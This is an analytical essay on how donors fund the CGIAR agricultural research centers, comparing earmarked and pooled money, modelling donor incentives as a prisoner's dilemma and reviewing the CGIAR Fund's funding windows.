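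| Ways of growing crops and keeping livestock, trees and fish | 17% |
| Protecting the environment | 19% |
| Saving biodiversity, mainly in seed collections | 10% |
| Policy | 14% |
| Training and other support for national research institutes | 23% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Breeding and research on farming methods together make up the 35% for productivity. Environmental and policy work both grew during the 1990s, according to Weltagrarbericht. Spending on rice and maize fell considerably between 1992 and 2002.

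Changes in bookkeeping can exaggerate the shift. The CGIAR's 2005 financial report grouped farming methods and environmental protection under "sustainable production", which accounted for 36% of spending in 2001, and listed breeding separately at 18%. Anyone comparing the old 35% for productivity with the new 18% for breeding would conclude that the work had halved, although both figures cover the same scientists in the same year. Elven and Krishnan corrected for this as well as they could.

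A bigger problem is that their figures don't separate restricted from unrestricted spending. In their detailed series on breeding and farming methods, the accounts for 1992–97 and 2002 covered only core spending. They scaled the core figures up to the total, which assumes an answer to the question of whether money outside the core went to the same subjects in the same proportions.

Even separate figures could mislead. In the example above, the director moved unrestricted money out of maize because a donor was paying for it, so an observer who looked only at the unrestricted money would think the center had lost interest in maize. To see the effect of earmarks, one would have to compare the total research of centers with different amounts of unrestricted money, or follow a center whose donors changed their terms for reasons unrelated to its research.

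The shift also has several good explanations besides earmarking. The CGIAR started to branch out in the 1970s, when most of its money was still unrestricted. Its members later chose to admit new centers. The agroforestry center joined in 1991 and has taken between 5.5% and 7% of spending since 1997, and the water institute took about 5% in 2005. Together, these two centers account for roughly a tenth of the budget.

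Some of the new work answered real needs. Intensive farming had damaged soils and used up groundwater, and high-yielding varieties are of little use without water. The regional shift in spending is also consistent with a response to need. Sub-Saharan Africa's share rose from 39% in 1992–96 to 52% in 2012–14, while Asia's fell from about 31% to 26% as Asian countries grew richer and paid for more of their own research. But donors also liked working in Africa, so the shift could also have come from their preferences.

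Fowler and Coffey (2026), two long-standing supporters of the centers, nevertheless write in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that many centers have strayed from their core work on farm productivity and have had limited impact elsewhere. They blame donors for favoring fashionable short projects, but they also blame the CGIAR's own strategy, which has eight science programs and five "impact areas" that range from nutrition to jobs. Funders and managers agreed on that strategy jointly. If a common strategy can spread money over so many goals, unrestricted money won't necessarily bring the centers back to plant breeding. Fowler and Coffey seem to recognize this, since they ask both for a narrower mission and for donors to give at least 75% of their regular research contributions as general support.

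Uma Lele, who led the World Bank's 2003 evaluation, makes a similar judgment about impact in Rural 21's *Moving towards "One CGIAR"*. She finds that the CGIAR's well-demonstrated successes are mostly in breeding, with some in policy research. But the effect of a new variety is much easier to demonstrate than the effect of advice on water law. A researcher can count the hectares planted with the variety, whereas a government that reforms its water law has usually listened to many people. This difference may partly explain the weaker record of the newer subjects, and that record doesn't establish that money moved into them was wasted.

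### Did pooled money make for better programs?

Program managers could direct pooled money but had little control over project grants, which nearly always belonged to a center. They used the pooled money for things that no project covered. The maize program, for instance, used it to respond quickly when a new disease broke out in East Africa. Some managers held competitions for research that involved several centers, and evaluators generally thought these grants helped start new work and get centers to cooperate. Bilateral projects rarely involved more than one center.

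But centers didn't have to compete for much of the pooled money. At least five programs, including those on rice and on forests, distributed most of their pooled money by a formula based on the unrestricted income each center had received before the reform. This avoided arguments among the centers, but it also tended to preserve whatever they were already doing, because program managers couldn't redirect money that was already committed. The drylands program had so little pooled money that most of it went to management and coordination.

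Birner and Byerlee suggested that a program needs at least 30–35% pooled money to bring the centers' work together. They based this on the programs that evaluators had judged successful and on "logic", and admitted that they had no strong evidence for it. According to their own report, evaluators most praised the joint work of the rice and maize programs, yet maize got less than a third of its money from the pool in 2014, which put it near or below the proposed minimum. The average for all programs was 41%. The program on water ran most of its research through competitive grants from the pool, and its staff gave the lowest scores when asked what the program had added.

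These comparisons cover only 15 programs, so they are weak evidence either way. A program may do well with little pooled money because it was already strong. Maize and rice breeders, for example, had decades of earlier work and long partnerships to build on. The water program had a harder subject, and the climate program, which had the largest pooled share, had less existing research to continue.

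The trend over time is also hard to reconcile with a sharp minimum. Holderness and colleagues report that the pooled share of program budgets fell from 35% in 2014 to 22% by 2020. (Their 2014 figure is lower than the 41% above, apparently because the two teams count different totals.) Over the same years, the programs published more in prominent journals, and evaluators still judged their overall performance solid. The lost money may still have made a difference, because papers from 2019 often rest on work that began years earlier, and better partnerships with universities explain part of the improvement. Work on gender and the evaluation of results, which few project donors wanted to fund, became vulnerable when pooled money was scarce.

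Project money paid for some of the decade's most successful work, including the Cereal Systems Initiative for South Asia, one of the few bilateral projects that several centers shared. In Bangladesh, CIMMYT worked under the initiative with iDE, a development organization, and with local businesspeople, who provided machinery services to farmers. Many farmers and businesses took up the model, though providers still had trouble getting loans for the machines. Holderness and colleagues also single out CIMMYT's work with the Mexican government. IFPRI, the food policy center, managed to combine separate projects into a fairly coherent program on nutrition and health.

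These cases show that earmarked work can succeed, but not what the same scientists would have done with unrestricted money. The machinery project is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that centers should stick to global public goods. Its main benefits were local, and many evaluators thought the CGIAR should leave that kind of work to others. But it got machines to farmers, which a published method for designing them might not have done.

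### Studies of returns to research

Economists have tried for decades to estimate what agricultural research pays back. A typical study of a new crop variety starts with the area on which farmers grow it and the extra harvest per hectare. It values that harvest, subtracts any extra costs to farmers, and credits the research center with part of the gain, since national institutes usually helped. Finally, it compares these gains with the cost of the research, giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. If farmers grow a variety on 2 million hectares and gain $50 on each, the benefit is $100 million a year. A center that deserves half the credit would get $50 million, to set against what it spent over the preceding decade or so. (These figures are invented.)

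Fowler and Coffey cite a return of ten dollars for every dollar spent on CGIAR crop breeding, and 221 million hectares under technologies that the CGIAR helped to develop. Even at half that return, the research would have been an excellent use of aid. Elven and Krishnan point to one likely source of error, which is that many researchers credit the whole gain in productivity to better varieties, although almost half of the CGIAR's productivity spending went to farming methods. If those methods also raised yields, a study that counts only the cost of breeding will overstate the return on breeding.

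Other researchers run experiments in which they offer a new variety to randomly chosen farmers and compare them with farmers who didn't get the offer. They have done this with flood-tolerant rice and with orange-fleshed sweet potato, which is rich in vitamin A. These trials estimate a variety's effect on farmers more reliably, but even the best of them doesn't compare scientists who have unrestricted funding with scientists who don't.

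A ratio of ten to one for all crop breeding has the same limitation, because it combines research that donors paid for on very different terms. To isolate the effect of restriction, economists would have to match the benefits of each piece of research with the kind of funding that paid for it. The CGIAR's system-wide accounts wouldn't help them much, because they haven't divided spending by subject since 2010. Donors' choices about what to restrict could also bias the comparison. If they tie their money to subjects that already look promising, restricted research will show high returns even if the restrictions do harm. If they tie it to neglected subjects and leave the promising ones to the centers, restriction will look worse than it is.

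None of the returns and evaluations discussed here makes a comparison that would solve this problem. Fowler and Coffey write that there is "consistent evidence across scientific disciplines" for long-term, flexible funding, but they don't name any of it. Evidence from other sciences would be relevant, though it would mix the length of a grant with the freedom to choose how to use it, which the CGIAR's experience separates. CGIAR reports that its impact assessment panel studied the returns on selected innovations in 2025 at the System Council's request. The panel has since commissioned five studies of causal impact on subjects such as seed systems and crop pests. These studies should help donors decide which innovations to support, but they aren't designed to compare ways of funding them.

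The high returns to the centers' research are hard to attribute to unrestricted funding. Agricultural research takes a long time to pay off, so much of the benefit that economists now measure comes from breeding that began in the 1970s and 1980s, when donors left most of their money unrestricted. But those breeders also had easier gains available, growing budgets, and less competition from companies and from national institutes in countries such as India and Brazil. A fall in returns on more recent research would be just as hard to interpret, because budgets, research subjects and funding terms all changed within the same few decades.

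## Why do donors earmark if they agree that pooling is better?

The CGIAR's donors endorsed common priorities year after year but kept earmarking their grants. They may have been insincere, but a donor can also sincerely want everyone to pool their money and still do better by earmarking its own.

### Two donors with $10 million each

An invented example shows how. Two donors each give $10 million to the same research organization. One cares most about rice and the other about livestock. A dollar spent on a donor's own topic is worth 1 to that donor and 0.2 to the other. A dollar spent on common work, such as a genebank, is worth 0.7 to each. (The units stand for anything a donor values, from fewer hungry children to a good photograph for the minister.)

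If both earmark, each gets 10 from its own topic and 2 from the other's, which makes 12. If both pool, the organization spends $20 million on common work and each gets 14. If only one earmarks, it gets 10 from its own topic and 7 from the common work, while the donor that pools gets 7 and 2:

| | The other donor earmarks | The other donor pools |
|---|---|---|
| A donor that earmarks gets | 12 | 17 |
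| A donor that pools gets | 9 | 14 |

Each donor gains 3 by earmarking, whatever the other does. So both earmark and get 12, although both would prefer 14. This is a prisoner's dilemma. As with free riding on a genebank, the donors end up with too little common work, but here neither holds any money back.

The dilemma exists only if a common dollar is worth between 0.6 and 1 to each donor. Below 0.6, mutual earmarking would beat pooling, and donors who praised pooling would be mistaken. Above 1, no donor would want to earmark.

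Donors may still be able to keep pooling, because they deal with each other every year. A donor that leaves the pool gains 3 this year. If the other donor then leaves too, the first loses 2 in every later year, so within two more years it is worse off overall. The threat of that loss could probably keep two patient donors in the pool. It would be harder with twenty, because a donor that leaves to punish one defector also hurts the eighteen that kept pooling.

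### What a donor gets from an earmark

The example assumes that a donor values its own topic more than common work. Mancur Olson gave one reason for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued that members of a large group seldom pay for a common benefit unless they also receive something that non-payers don't. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984), modeled contributions that yield both a public and a private benefit. James Andreoni's 1990 paper on "impure altruism" added the satisfaction people get from giving.

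For an aid agency, the private benefits of earmarking are mostly visibility and national interest. A new maize variety helps farmers no matter who paid for it, but only the donor of the maize project can put its flag on the seed bags. *The rise of multi-bi aid and the proliferation of trust funds* (Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Eichenauer, 2014) describes how these benefits became more important after the Cold War. Aid had lost its strategic purpose and voters were growing skeptical, so governments may have made their aid more visible and linked it to trade or migration. A private benefit can also do some good, since a donor that would otherwise free ride may give to get it.

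Another explanation is that an earmark lets a donor direct its money without first reaching agreement with other donors. This draws on principal-agent theory, in which a principal hires an agent to act for it and can't fully observe what the agent does. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) applies the theory to the World Bank, treating its member governments as a collective principal that has to agree before it can give instructions. When they disagree, the Bank's staff gain freedom to follow their own preferences. A donor that earmarks becomes the only principal for its own project, and the organization ends up with dozens of separate principals, a situation that *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes in general form. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and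 Reinsberg, 2023) argues that donors' preferences grew further apart after 1990, which made it harder to agree on what common money was for.

Donors may also distrust the organization itself. Its staff may work less hard than donors would like, or favor subjects they find interesting. But such distrust can't fully explain earmarking, because donors often choose the World Bank to manage earmarked money because they trust its accounting. *Contractors or Collectives?* (Barder, Ritchie and Rogerson, 2019) mentions the Bank's reputation as a "safe pair of hands". These donors presumably doubt the Bank's priorities, or its ability to change them quickly.

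Donors also earmark because they have to account for their spending. Parliaments and auditors ask an aid minister what the money achieved, and an unrestricted contribution gives the minister no particular school or crop variety to point to. A foundation's staff have the same difficulty with their trustees. Accountability can also push governments to give up control over aid. Helen Milner argued in *Why Multilateralism?* (2006) that voters who suspect their government of using aid for political ends are reassured when it gives the money to an international organization. An earmarked grant to such an organization offers the minister some of that reassurance for voters, along with something specific to point to.

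In a survey of government donors that Reinsberg and colleagues cite, influence over the organization was the most common reason for earmarking. Officials also earmark for practical reasons. A Dutch official told World Bank evaluators that his government had decided to raise education aid by 15% and that so much money was hard to spend through its own projects. Trust funds, accounts in which an organization holds earmarked money apart from its own, solved the problem. Recipients often want earmarking as much as donors do. Departments in international organizations compete for trust funds because the money makes them less dependent on senior managers, much as project grants give a CGIAR center more independence.

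### How much money can a pool afford to lose?

So far each donor in the example gives $10 million whatever the rules. Suppose they now agree to pool all gifts. The minister who could defend $10 million for livestock may not get $10 million through parliament for "common work". If each donor gives *g* million dollars, each gets 0.7 × 2*g*, or 1.4*g*. Under mutual earmarking each got 12. Pooling is therefore better only if 1.4*g* is more than 12, which means each donor must still give more than about $8.6 million. Both donors are better off if a rule against earmarks reduces the organization's income by 10%, but worse off if the reduction is 20%.

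The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Donors | Value of a common dollar to each | Each must still give more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | $8.6m |
| 2 | 0.8 | $7.5m |
| 10 | 0.7 | $4.0m |
| 10 | 0.4 | $7.0m |

With ten donors, each with its own topic, the pool can lose more than half of its income and still be worthwhile, because every common dollar benefits all ten. This probably overstates the case for pooling, since the more donors there are, the less likely they are to agree on what common work is worth doing. If the value of common work to each donor falls to 0.4, the threshold rises again to $7 million.

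A donor may still get some value from money it withholds from the pool. If it spends that money on its own aid projects, and these are worth 0.8 per dollar to it and nothing to the other donor, the two-donor threshold falls from $8.6 million to about $6.7 million. The research organization still loses the whole amount withheld.

The case for banning earmarks or taxing them heavily therefore depends on how much of the earmarked money is additional, meaning that donors would not have given it without the right to earmark.

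### Would the money have come anyway?

Nobody can observe what a donor would have given under other rules, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Devpolicy Blog (2011) compared contributions to the World Bank's trust funds with unrestricted contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that makes grants and cheap loans to poor countries. Between the Bank's financial years 2006 and 2010, donors raised their trust-fund payments from $4.4 billion to $11.4 billion a year, while their payments to IDA stayed at about $7–8 billion. The earmarked money clearly didn't reduce IDA's existing income, but it may have limited IDA's growth if donors with rising aid budgets would otherwise have given IDA more.

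Longer data series have the same ambiguity. Donor governments' unrestricted contributions to international organizations rose by just over 40% between 2011 and 2021, while earmarked contributions almost doubled, according to Development Initiatives' *Trends in ODA through multilateral organisations* (ODA is official development assistance, the formal name for aid). Heinzel and colleagues conclude from the trend since 1990 that earmarked money has mainly added to unrestricted money. But they leave open whether unrestricted money would have grown more without earmarking, which we can't determine from the trend.

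Reinsberg and colleagues found that donors' earmarked and unrestricted aid tended to rise together, whereas one should fall as the other rises if earmarked aid simply replaced unrestricted aid. Using data on 21 donor governments from 1990 to 2012, they compared each donor with itself over time, so that permanent differences between donors, such as Norway's generosity, couldn't produce the result. They estimated that a donor with no earmarked aid would have kept its unrestricted contributions flat, while one that earmarked $6 billion a year would have raised them by about $200 million a year.

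They call these results a rough first assessment and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The most obvious problem is that a government with a growing aid budget will probably spend more on everything. The $6 billion figure is also far above what a typical donor gives, since all donors together gave only $19 billion in earmarked aid in 2012. So the study is decent evidence against the claim that every earmarked dollar displaces an unrestricted one, but weak evidence that earmarking attracts new money.

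IEG, the World Bank's evaluation department, examined the Bank's trust funds in 2011. Donors had put $57.5 billion into them between 2002 and 2010, more than they gave to IDA. Bretton Woods Project (2011), a group that monitors the Bank, reported that the evaluators found "no clear evidence" that the trust funds had added resources. Devex, a development news site, later made the much stronger claim that the evaluation had found the money was not additional. If evaluators can't see what donors would otherwise have done, they will find no clear evidence of additional money even when there is some. IEG recommended that the Bank keep accepting trust funds, but on stricter terms.

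Some earmarked money is more likely to be additional. Donors negotiate their contributions to IDA together, and each watches its share of the total. Barder and colleagues note that a government willing to give more than its share may find the extra hard to defend at home. It can give that money to a trust fund instead, where the money counts as the country's own bilateral aid. Donors also used trust funds to pay for work in the West Bank and Gaza, which the Bank couldn't support with its ordinary money because it may deal only with member states.

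Barder and colleagues nevertheless think donors could move a good deal of money back. They calculate that contributions to IDA could rise by up to 30% if the donors that use trust funds most heavily cut back to the level of the typical donor and gave IDA the difference. This assumes that no money is lost in the move. If a quarter of it were lost, IDA would gain 22.5% and the Bank as a whole would lose money. As I read it, the evidence doesn't narrow down how much would be lost, and no study provides the percentage that the threshold requires.

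### Do earmarked projects do worse?

A pool can also lose more money and still be worthwhile if the organization uses unrestricted money better. Heinzel and colleagues tested whether earmarked projects perform worse, using 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was. World Bank evaluators rate how well the Bank's staff designed and supervised each project on a scale from 1 to 6. After adjusting for country, sector and year of approval, Heinzel and colleagues found that earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower, equivalent to six in every hundred projects dropping by one point.

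Supervision costs differed much more. Among roughly 3,100 World Bank projects with cost data, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise. Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to the extra reports and procedures that donors demand.

Earmarked projects might also do worse because donors choose politically attractive projects that would go badly under any funding. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues used the fact that earmarking was more common in some types of World Bank loan than in others. A project's loan type affects its chance of being earmarked but is unrelated to how much a donor likes that project. The results held up, though the method works only if loan types don't affect staff performance in ways the researchers didn't control for.

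The difference disappeared when the researchers looked at whether projects achieved their objectives instead of how well staff did their work. When they tested each lender separately, earmarked projects had lower ratings at four of the five, but the difference was statistically clear only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The factor of 1.5 applies only to the cost of supervision. Ihl, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*, a review of 36 studies, instead describe the projects themselves as 1.5 times more expensive. If supervision makes up 2% of a project's cost (an invented figure), earmarking adds only 1% to the total.

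Other studies in the review found larger effects. In a 2024 study, Heinzel and Reinsberg found that World Bank projects with unrestricted funding raised local economic activity by 3%, compared with 1.6% for projects with trust-fund money. If the two kinds of project cost about the same, an unrestricted dollar achieved nearly twice as much, and a pool could lose almost half its income and still achieve more. This is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.06 points in ratings and no clear difference in whether projects met their objectives. The studies measure different things, but a donor would draw very different conclusions from them.

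*Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2025) found that United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) projects with a larger share of unrestricted money did worse on output, the immediate products of a project. But according to Ihl and colleagues, the same projects did better at achieving their objectives and at raising the local Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, health and education. So a donor will favor earmarking if it judges UNDP by its output rather than waiting for these results.

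Evidence on whole organizations is thinner. In 64 assessments by a network of donor governments, organizations with more earmarked money scored lower on internal processes such as planning, but not on results (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya 2024, *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*). A study of 15 UN agencies between 2002 and 2015 found that those relying more on earmarked money had a smaller share of staff on permanent contracts. Many of the other findings on flexibility come from interviews, often with staff of organizations that want more unrestricted money.

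Those staff often complain that earmarked money is unpredictable. Reinsberg and colleagues found little sign of this in donors' totals. Between 2002 and 2012, the typical donor's earmarked aid varied from year to year by about 41% of its average, compared with 39% for its unrestricted aid to international organizations. But a donor's total can be steady while the amount it gives to any one agency or subject varies a lot, and each agency has to plan around the money it receives.

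Almost none of this evidence concerns research, where earmarking could do more harm because results take longer than they do for a school or a road. Comparisons between projects could also understate the harm, because earmarked and unrestricted projects at the World Bank share the same managers and offices. If earmarking weakens the Bank as a whole, for example by using up its unrestricted money, both kinds of project suffer and the difference between them doesn't reflect the damage.

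### What donors can get right

The UNDP result on output gives some support to the idea that unrestricted money can make an organization complacent. Managers of several CGIAR programs distributed pooled money according to what each center used to receive, which is roughly what one would expect from managers who didn't have to win the money again. A donor that dislikes the results of an unrestricted grant can complain or cut the whole grant, while a donor that earmarks can move its money from a failing program to a successful one without affecting the rest of the organization. Reinsberg and colleagues cite reports that competition for earmarked grants raised efficiency at UNDP, but most of the studies they review found duplicated work and internal conflict.

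Donors sometimes know things that headquarters doesn't. A government with its own staff in Zambia may hear about a new maize disease before a program committee in another country takes it up. The 2011 evaluation of World Bank trust funds is consistent with this. Evaluators judged single-country funds the most effective, whether they had one donor or several, and funds with one donor and many recipient countries the least effective. An earmark seems to help most when it responds to a need in a particular place, and least when it applies one donor's preference across many countries.

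Earmarks can also let a minority of donors fund work that the others don't favor. A pooled fund that decides by consensus or majority will tend to support what most donors already favor. The Nordic Trust Fund, which Scandinavian governments set up at the World Bank with about $20 million, brought human rights into the Bank's projects when many member governments found the subject controversial. The Bank's board didn't have to approve the fund, although the Nordic countries' director asked the other members whether they objected. In *Earmarked Funding and the Performance of International Organizations*, Reinsberg (2023) studied three UN food and agriculture agencies and found that earmarked money could lead an agency to take up a neglected subject within its mandate, such as climate change.

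For research, the best argument for earmarking may be that it lets several funders judge ideas independently, because experts often disagree about which approaches will work. Suppose a funding committee wrongly rejects a promising idea 30% of the time. If researchers can apply to two funders who judge independently, both will reject it only 9% of the time. Two funders will also support more bad ideas: if each wrongly accepts a bad idea 10% of the time, at least one will do so 19% of the time. That is often worth accepting, since a failed project loses only its budget and a missed breakthrough can be a far greater loss. But the calculation holds only if the funders judge independently, and donors who read the same reports and follow the same fashions will reject the same ideas.

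Barder and colleagues raise a different objection, that every useful exception makes reform less urgent. The World Bank's founders designed it to lend to individual countries, and it is badly suited to paying for things that benefit the whole world. Trust funds let donors pay for these things anyway, which gave them less reason to fix the Bank's basic rules. The funds also draw the attention of managers and staff away from the work that the members chose together.

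How tightly a donor earmarks its money also matters. According to Ihl and colleagues, loosely earmarked funding for UN agencies, such as funding for a broad theme, tends to support better coordination than funding for a single short project. Swedish funding of this kind let UN agencies plan ahead, largely because it was long-term and predictable. A donor could therefore protect a neglected research approach with a long grant for the whole subject and let the scientists choose the experiments.

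### Ways to make pooling pay

Both donors in the example will pool only if a pooled dollar is worth at least as much to each of them as a tied one. Without intervention, a pooled dollar is worth 0.7 to each donor, compared with 1 for a tied dollar.

A third funder could match pooled money. If it adds 43 cents to each pooled dollar, that dollar pays for $1.43 of common work, which is worth 1 to the donor, the same as an earmarked dollar. With a slightly larger match, both donors will prefer to pool. This costs the third funder about $8.6 million, and each donor gets 20. If the third funder instead spent the $8.6 million directly on common work and let the others earmark, each donor would get only 18. Matching therefore produces more value from the same money, but only if the third funder refuses to match earmarked gifts. The World Bank did not exclude them when it matched contributions to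 the CGIAR in the 1990s. The match also has to be large. At the rate of about 18 cents that the CGIAR's secretariat had calculated, a pooled dollar would be worth only 0.82 to the donor.

A levy on tied money is easier to introduce, since it needs no rich third party, but it does little to change a donor's choice. If the organization takes 2 cents of every tied dollar, as the CGIAR does, and spends them on common work, the donor loses 2 cents of work on its own topic and gets common work it values at 1.4 cents. Its tied dollar is still worth 99.4 cents to it. Even at a rate of 50%, the tied dollar would be worth 85 cents, which is more than a pooled dollar. A modest levy is best understood as a compulsory contribution to common costs. The UN decided on a 1% levy on tightly earmarked contributions for development work, and Barder and colleagues doubted that a charge of that size would have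 much effect at the World Bank.

Levies also have to be uniform. According to Ihl and colleagues, UN agencies have kept their administrative charges low to attract earmarked grants. A common rate of 8% was meant to limit this competition, but it has been hard to maintain because agencies' real costs differ so much. The World Bank charged most trust funds 5% in 2019, with lower rates on amounts above $50 million, and deliberately set its fees below full cost.

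A fund can also give more votes to donors that pool more. Suppose votes decide how to spend half of the pool, and each donor uses its votes for its own topic. If both pool, they have equal votes and each gets 13. If one leaves to earmark its $10 million, it gets 14.5, because the other donor now controls all the votes. The temptation to leave falls from 3 to 1.5, but the advantage of pooling over mutual earmarking also falls, from 2 to 1. If votes decided everything, each donor would direct $10 million to its own topic, which is the same as earmarking. Votes are more useful when they also cover money from elsewhere, such as a levy or a third donor's unrestricted grant, because a donor that leaves then loses its say over that money too.

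Barder and colleagues prefer to make unrestricted funding more rewarding for donors. They suggest that the World Bank link its core work to specific results, so that a minister can tell parliament how many vaccinations the country's share paid for. This costs little and should satisfy donors who mainly want visibility. It does nothing for donors who want influence, which is the motive donors most often admit to. For them, Barder and colleagues propose that new earmarked funds go through the Bank's main decision-making bodies. A minority of donors could still get a project approved if it fitted the common priorities and they could show that their money was additional. The second condition would be hard to check, because every donor has a reason to claim that it would otherwise have given nothing.

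The World Bank has been merging small trust funds into larger "umbrella" programs. In the 2019 financial year it had 529 trust funds, and 70% of them held 7% of the money. Merging them has reduced administrative costs, but a donor still gains just as much from earmarking.

Voluntary targets don't change what a donor gains by earmarking either. At the 2016 World Humanitarian Summit, donors and aid agencies launched the Grand Bargain, which called on donors to give at least 30% of their humanitarian funding without earmarks or with only loose ones. It had more than 70 signatories by 2025, but the Lowy Institute describes the effort to reduce earmarking as stalled.

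Compulsory contributions appear to prevent earmarking much better. Development Initiatives found that donors earmarked 73% of their aid to UN agencies in 2021 and 24% of their aid to the World Bank, but only 2% of their aid to the institutions of the European Union. EU members have to pay into a common budget, and a government that dislikes one of the aid programs can't take its share elsewhere. Donors to a voluntary research fund can leave, so any rule strict enough to stop them earmarking may also drive some of them away.

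## Why did the common fund of 2011 not end earmarking?

In 2008 an independent panel led by Elizabeth McAllister reviewed the whole CGIAR and found that the centers were in a "quiet financial crisis". McAllister's slides on the review, in the Graduate Institute's *Bringing Together the Best of Science and the Best of Development* (2019), show that the CGIAR received hardly more in 2007 than in 1995 after inflation, while restricted money had become the larger part:

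| In 2007 prices | 1995 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | $302m | $179m |
| Restricted | $175m | $316m |
| Total | $477m | $495m |
| Restricted share | 37% | 64% |

Restricted money rose by $141 million, more than the $123 million fall in unrestricted money. Between 1992 and 2001, the rise in restricted money had offset less than half of the fall in unrestricted money. Donors in this later period may therefore mostly have been restricting money they used to give freely, although the totals don't show whether the donors who gave less unrestricted money were the same ones who gave more restricted money.

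Much of the restricted money came in small grants. By 2007 four of the centers together had around 350 grants of less than $100,000 each, many more than in 1999. The panel thought that such grants distracted centers from their strategy and made them compete when they should have been cooperating. It also criticized donors for micromanaging. Nobody could act for the CGIAR as a whole, which had fifteen centers, more than 200 center board members and a nonbinding charter.

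The panel proposed a bargain much like the one Hayami and colleagues had suggested five years earlier. Donors would put their money into a common fund and go back to unrestricted funding. In return, the centers would form a consortium with its own board, work to a strategy agreed with the donors, and charge every project its full cost. One risk listed in McAllister's slides was that donors might not truly commit to much more unrestricted money. The centers had reason to hope they would. The board of CIMMYT, the maize and wheat center, endorsed the idea and wrote that a significant fund would be "a potent signal of political commitment by the donors".

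The donors approved a reform plan at their annual meeting in 2008 and launched the CGIAR Fund in December 2010. A Fund Council of donors and other stakeholders governed it, and a separate Consortium Board represented the centers. But the donors kept the principle of donor sovereignty, according to the CGIAR's mid-term review of the reform, so no donor had to use the Fund.

### From one window to three

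The best account of the Fund's early years is CGIAR (2016), a discussion paper by Jonathan Wadsworth, who ran the Fund Office, the Fund Council's secretariat at the World Bank. He writes that donors first meant to pool all their money in a single fund.

Some donors then asked to choose between research programs, because an aid agency might have money for forestry or health that it couldn't spend on agriculture in general. This request led to Window 2. Other donors wanted to keep supporting particular centers, for historical or geopolitical reasons, but also to count as Fund donors and be eligible for the Fund Council. They got Window 3, which was supposed to be temporary and to carry unrestricted money for centers while these donors got used to funding programs.

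Neither expectation held. Donors used Window 3 to fund projects under side agreements with the centers, and "reacted strongly" whenever anyone suggested closing it. So the Fund allowed almost every kind of earmarking before it paid for any research.

Windows 1 and 2 funded the fifteen CGIAR Research Programs and a program for the genebanks, each with a lead center. The Fund Council approved a two-part budget for each program, with one cap on pooled money and another on Window 3 and bilateral money. The programs therefore served both to organize research and to get donors to pay for a shared plan, whichever channel they used.

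### One dollar through each channel

A donor that gave money through Window 1 signed an agreement with the World Bank, the Fund's trustee, and after that had a say only through the Fund Council. The Council set the program budgets, usually for several years at once. Each year the Consortium drew up a plan that divided Window 1 money among the programs and sent it to the Council for information, not approval. The Bank then paid the lead centers, whose program managers divided the money among the participating centers. Some Window 1 money also went to the CGIAR's central costs.

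With a Window 2 dollar the donor named the program. From there it took the same path, and the lead center received Window 1 and Window 2 money as one payment. But the Fund used a program's Window 2 money first and added Window 1 money only up to the approved budget. Suppose a program has an approved pooled budget of $40 million and Window 2 donors have given it $25 million:

| | Window 2 | Window 1 | Program receives |
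|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $25m | $15m | $40m |
| Another donor gives $5m through Window 2 | $30m | $10m | $40m |

The new donor has named its favorite program, but that program gets nothing extra because the $5 million of Window 1 money goes to another program instead. This is an absorbed earmark, and anyone who cares about the common plan should welcome it.

The program's leaders had an incentive to raise the $5 million through Window 3 or a bilateral grant instead, because they could then keep it as well as the full $15 million from Window 1, provided the program stayed under its overall cap. The World Bank's gap-filling formula had created almost the same incentive before 1995. Lead centers argued that they shouldn't lose Window 1 money for attracting Window 2 donors, and some of those donors wanted their gifts to add to Window 1 money, not replace it. Most programs were short of their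 approved pooled budgets, which gave the Consortium room to relax the rule. The rule still had some effect. The livestock and fish program got only 4% of its pooled money from Window 1, because Window 2 donors had already supplied nearly all of its budget.

Donors chose which center received their Window 3 money, and a side agreement usually specified the project. The Fund Council and the Consortium had no say in these choices, and the World Bank only deducted the 2% levy and passed on the rest. The work was supposed to fit into one of the research programs.

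A donor paid bilateral funds directly to a center under a contract between the two. The center might consider the project outside every program, and the central bodies found it hard to collect the levy once the center had the money.

### How much money came through each channel

| Year | Total | Window 1 | Window 2 | Pooled (1 + 2) | Window 3 | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $896m | 29% | 6% | 35% | 8% | 57% |
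| 2012 | $996m | 19% | 13% | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| 2013 | $1,155m | 19% | 12% | 31% | 26% | 44% |
| 2014 | $991m | 19% | 11% | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| 2015 (estimate) | about $1,010m | 11% | 12% | 23% | 28% | 49% |
| 2016 (projection, programs only) | about $880m | | | 27% | 73% with bilateral | |
| 2017 | $849m | | | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| 2018 | $850m | | | 22% | 31% | 44% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The rows for 2011–14 add the money the Fund received, according to Wadsworth, to what the centers spent from bilateral grants. The bilateral figure for 2015 comes from shares Wadsworth gives, which are based on the centers' own projections. The row for 2016 is half of a two-year projection for the research programs alone. The last two rows show revenue, from CGIAR's *Funding and finance highlights from 2017* and *Financial highlights from 2018*, and leave out 3% of other income.

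The first row also makes Window 1's starting level look too high. The World Bank normally gave $50 million a year, but two of its annual payments fell in 2011. Without the second one, Window 1 would have started at about $210 million instead of $260 million. Window 1 fell to $189 million in 2014 and $109 million in 2015.

### Did the Fund make the CGIAR grow?

Wadsworth claims that the CGIAR's yearly spending grew faster after the Fund began than at any other time in its 45 years. Spending rose 68% from the Fund's creation to 2014, when it reached $1.1 billion, compared with 51% over the preceding five years.

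The claim is true in dollars but wrong in percentage terms. The CGIAR grew by more than 14% a year after inflation in its first decade, whereas Wadsworth's figure for the Fund's years is 14% before inflation.

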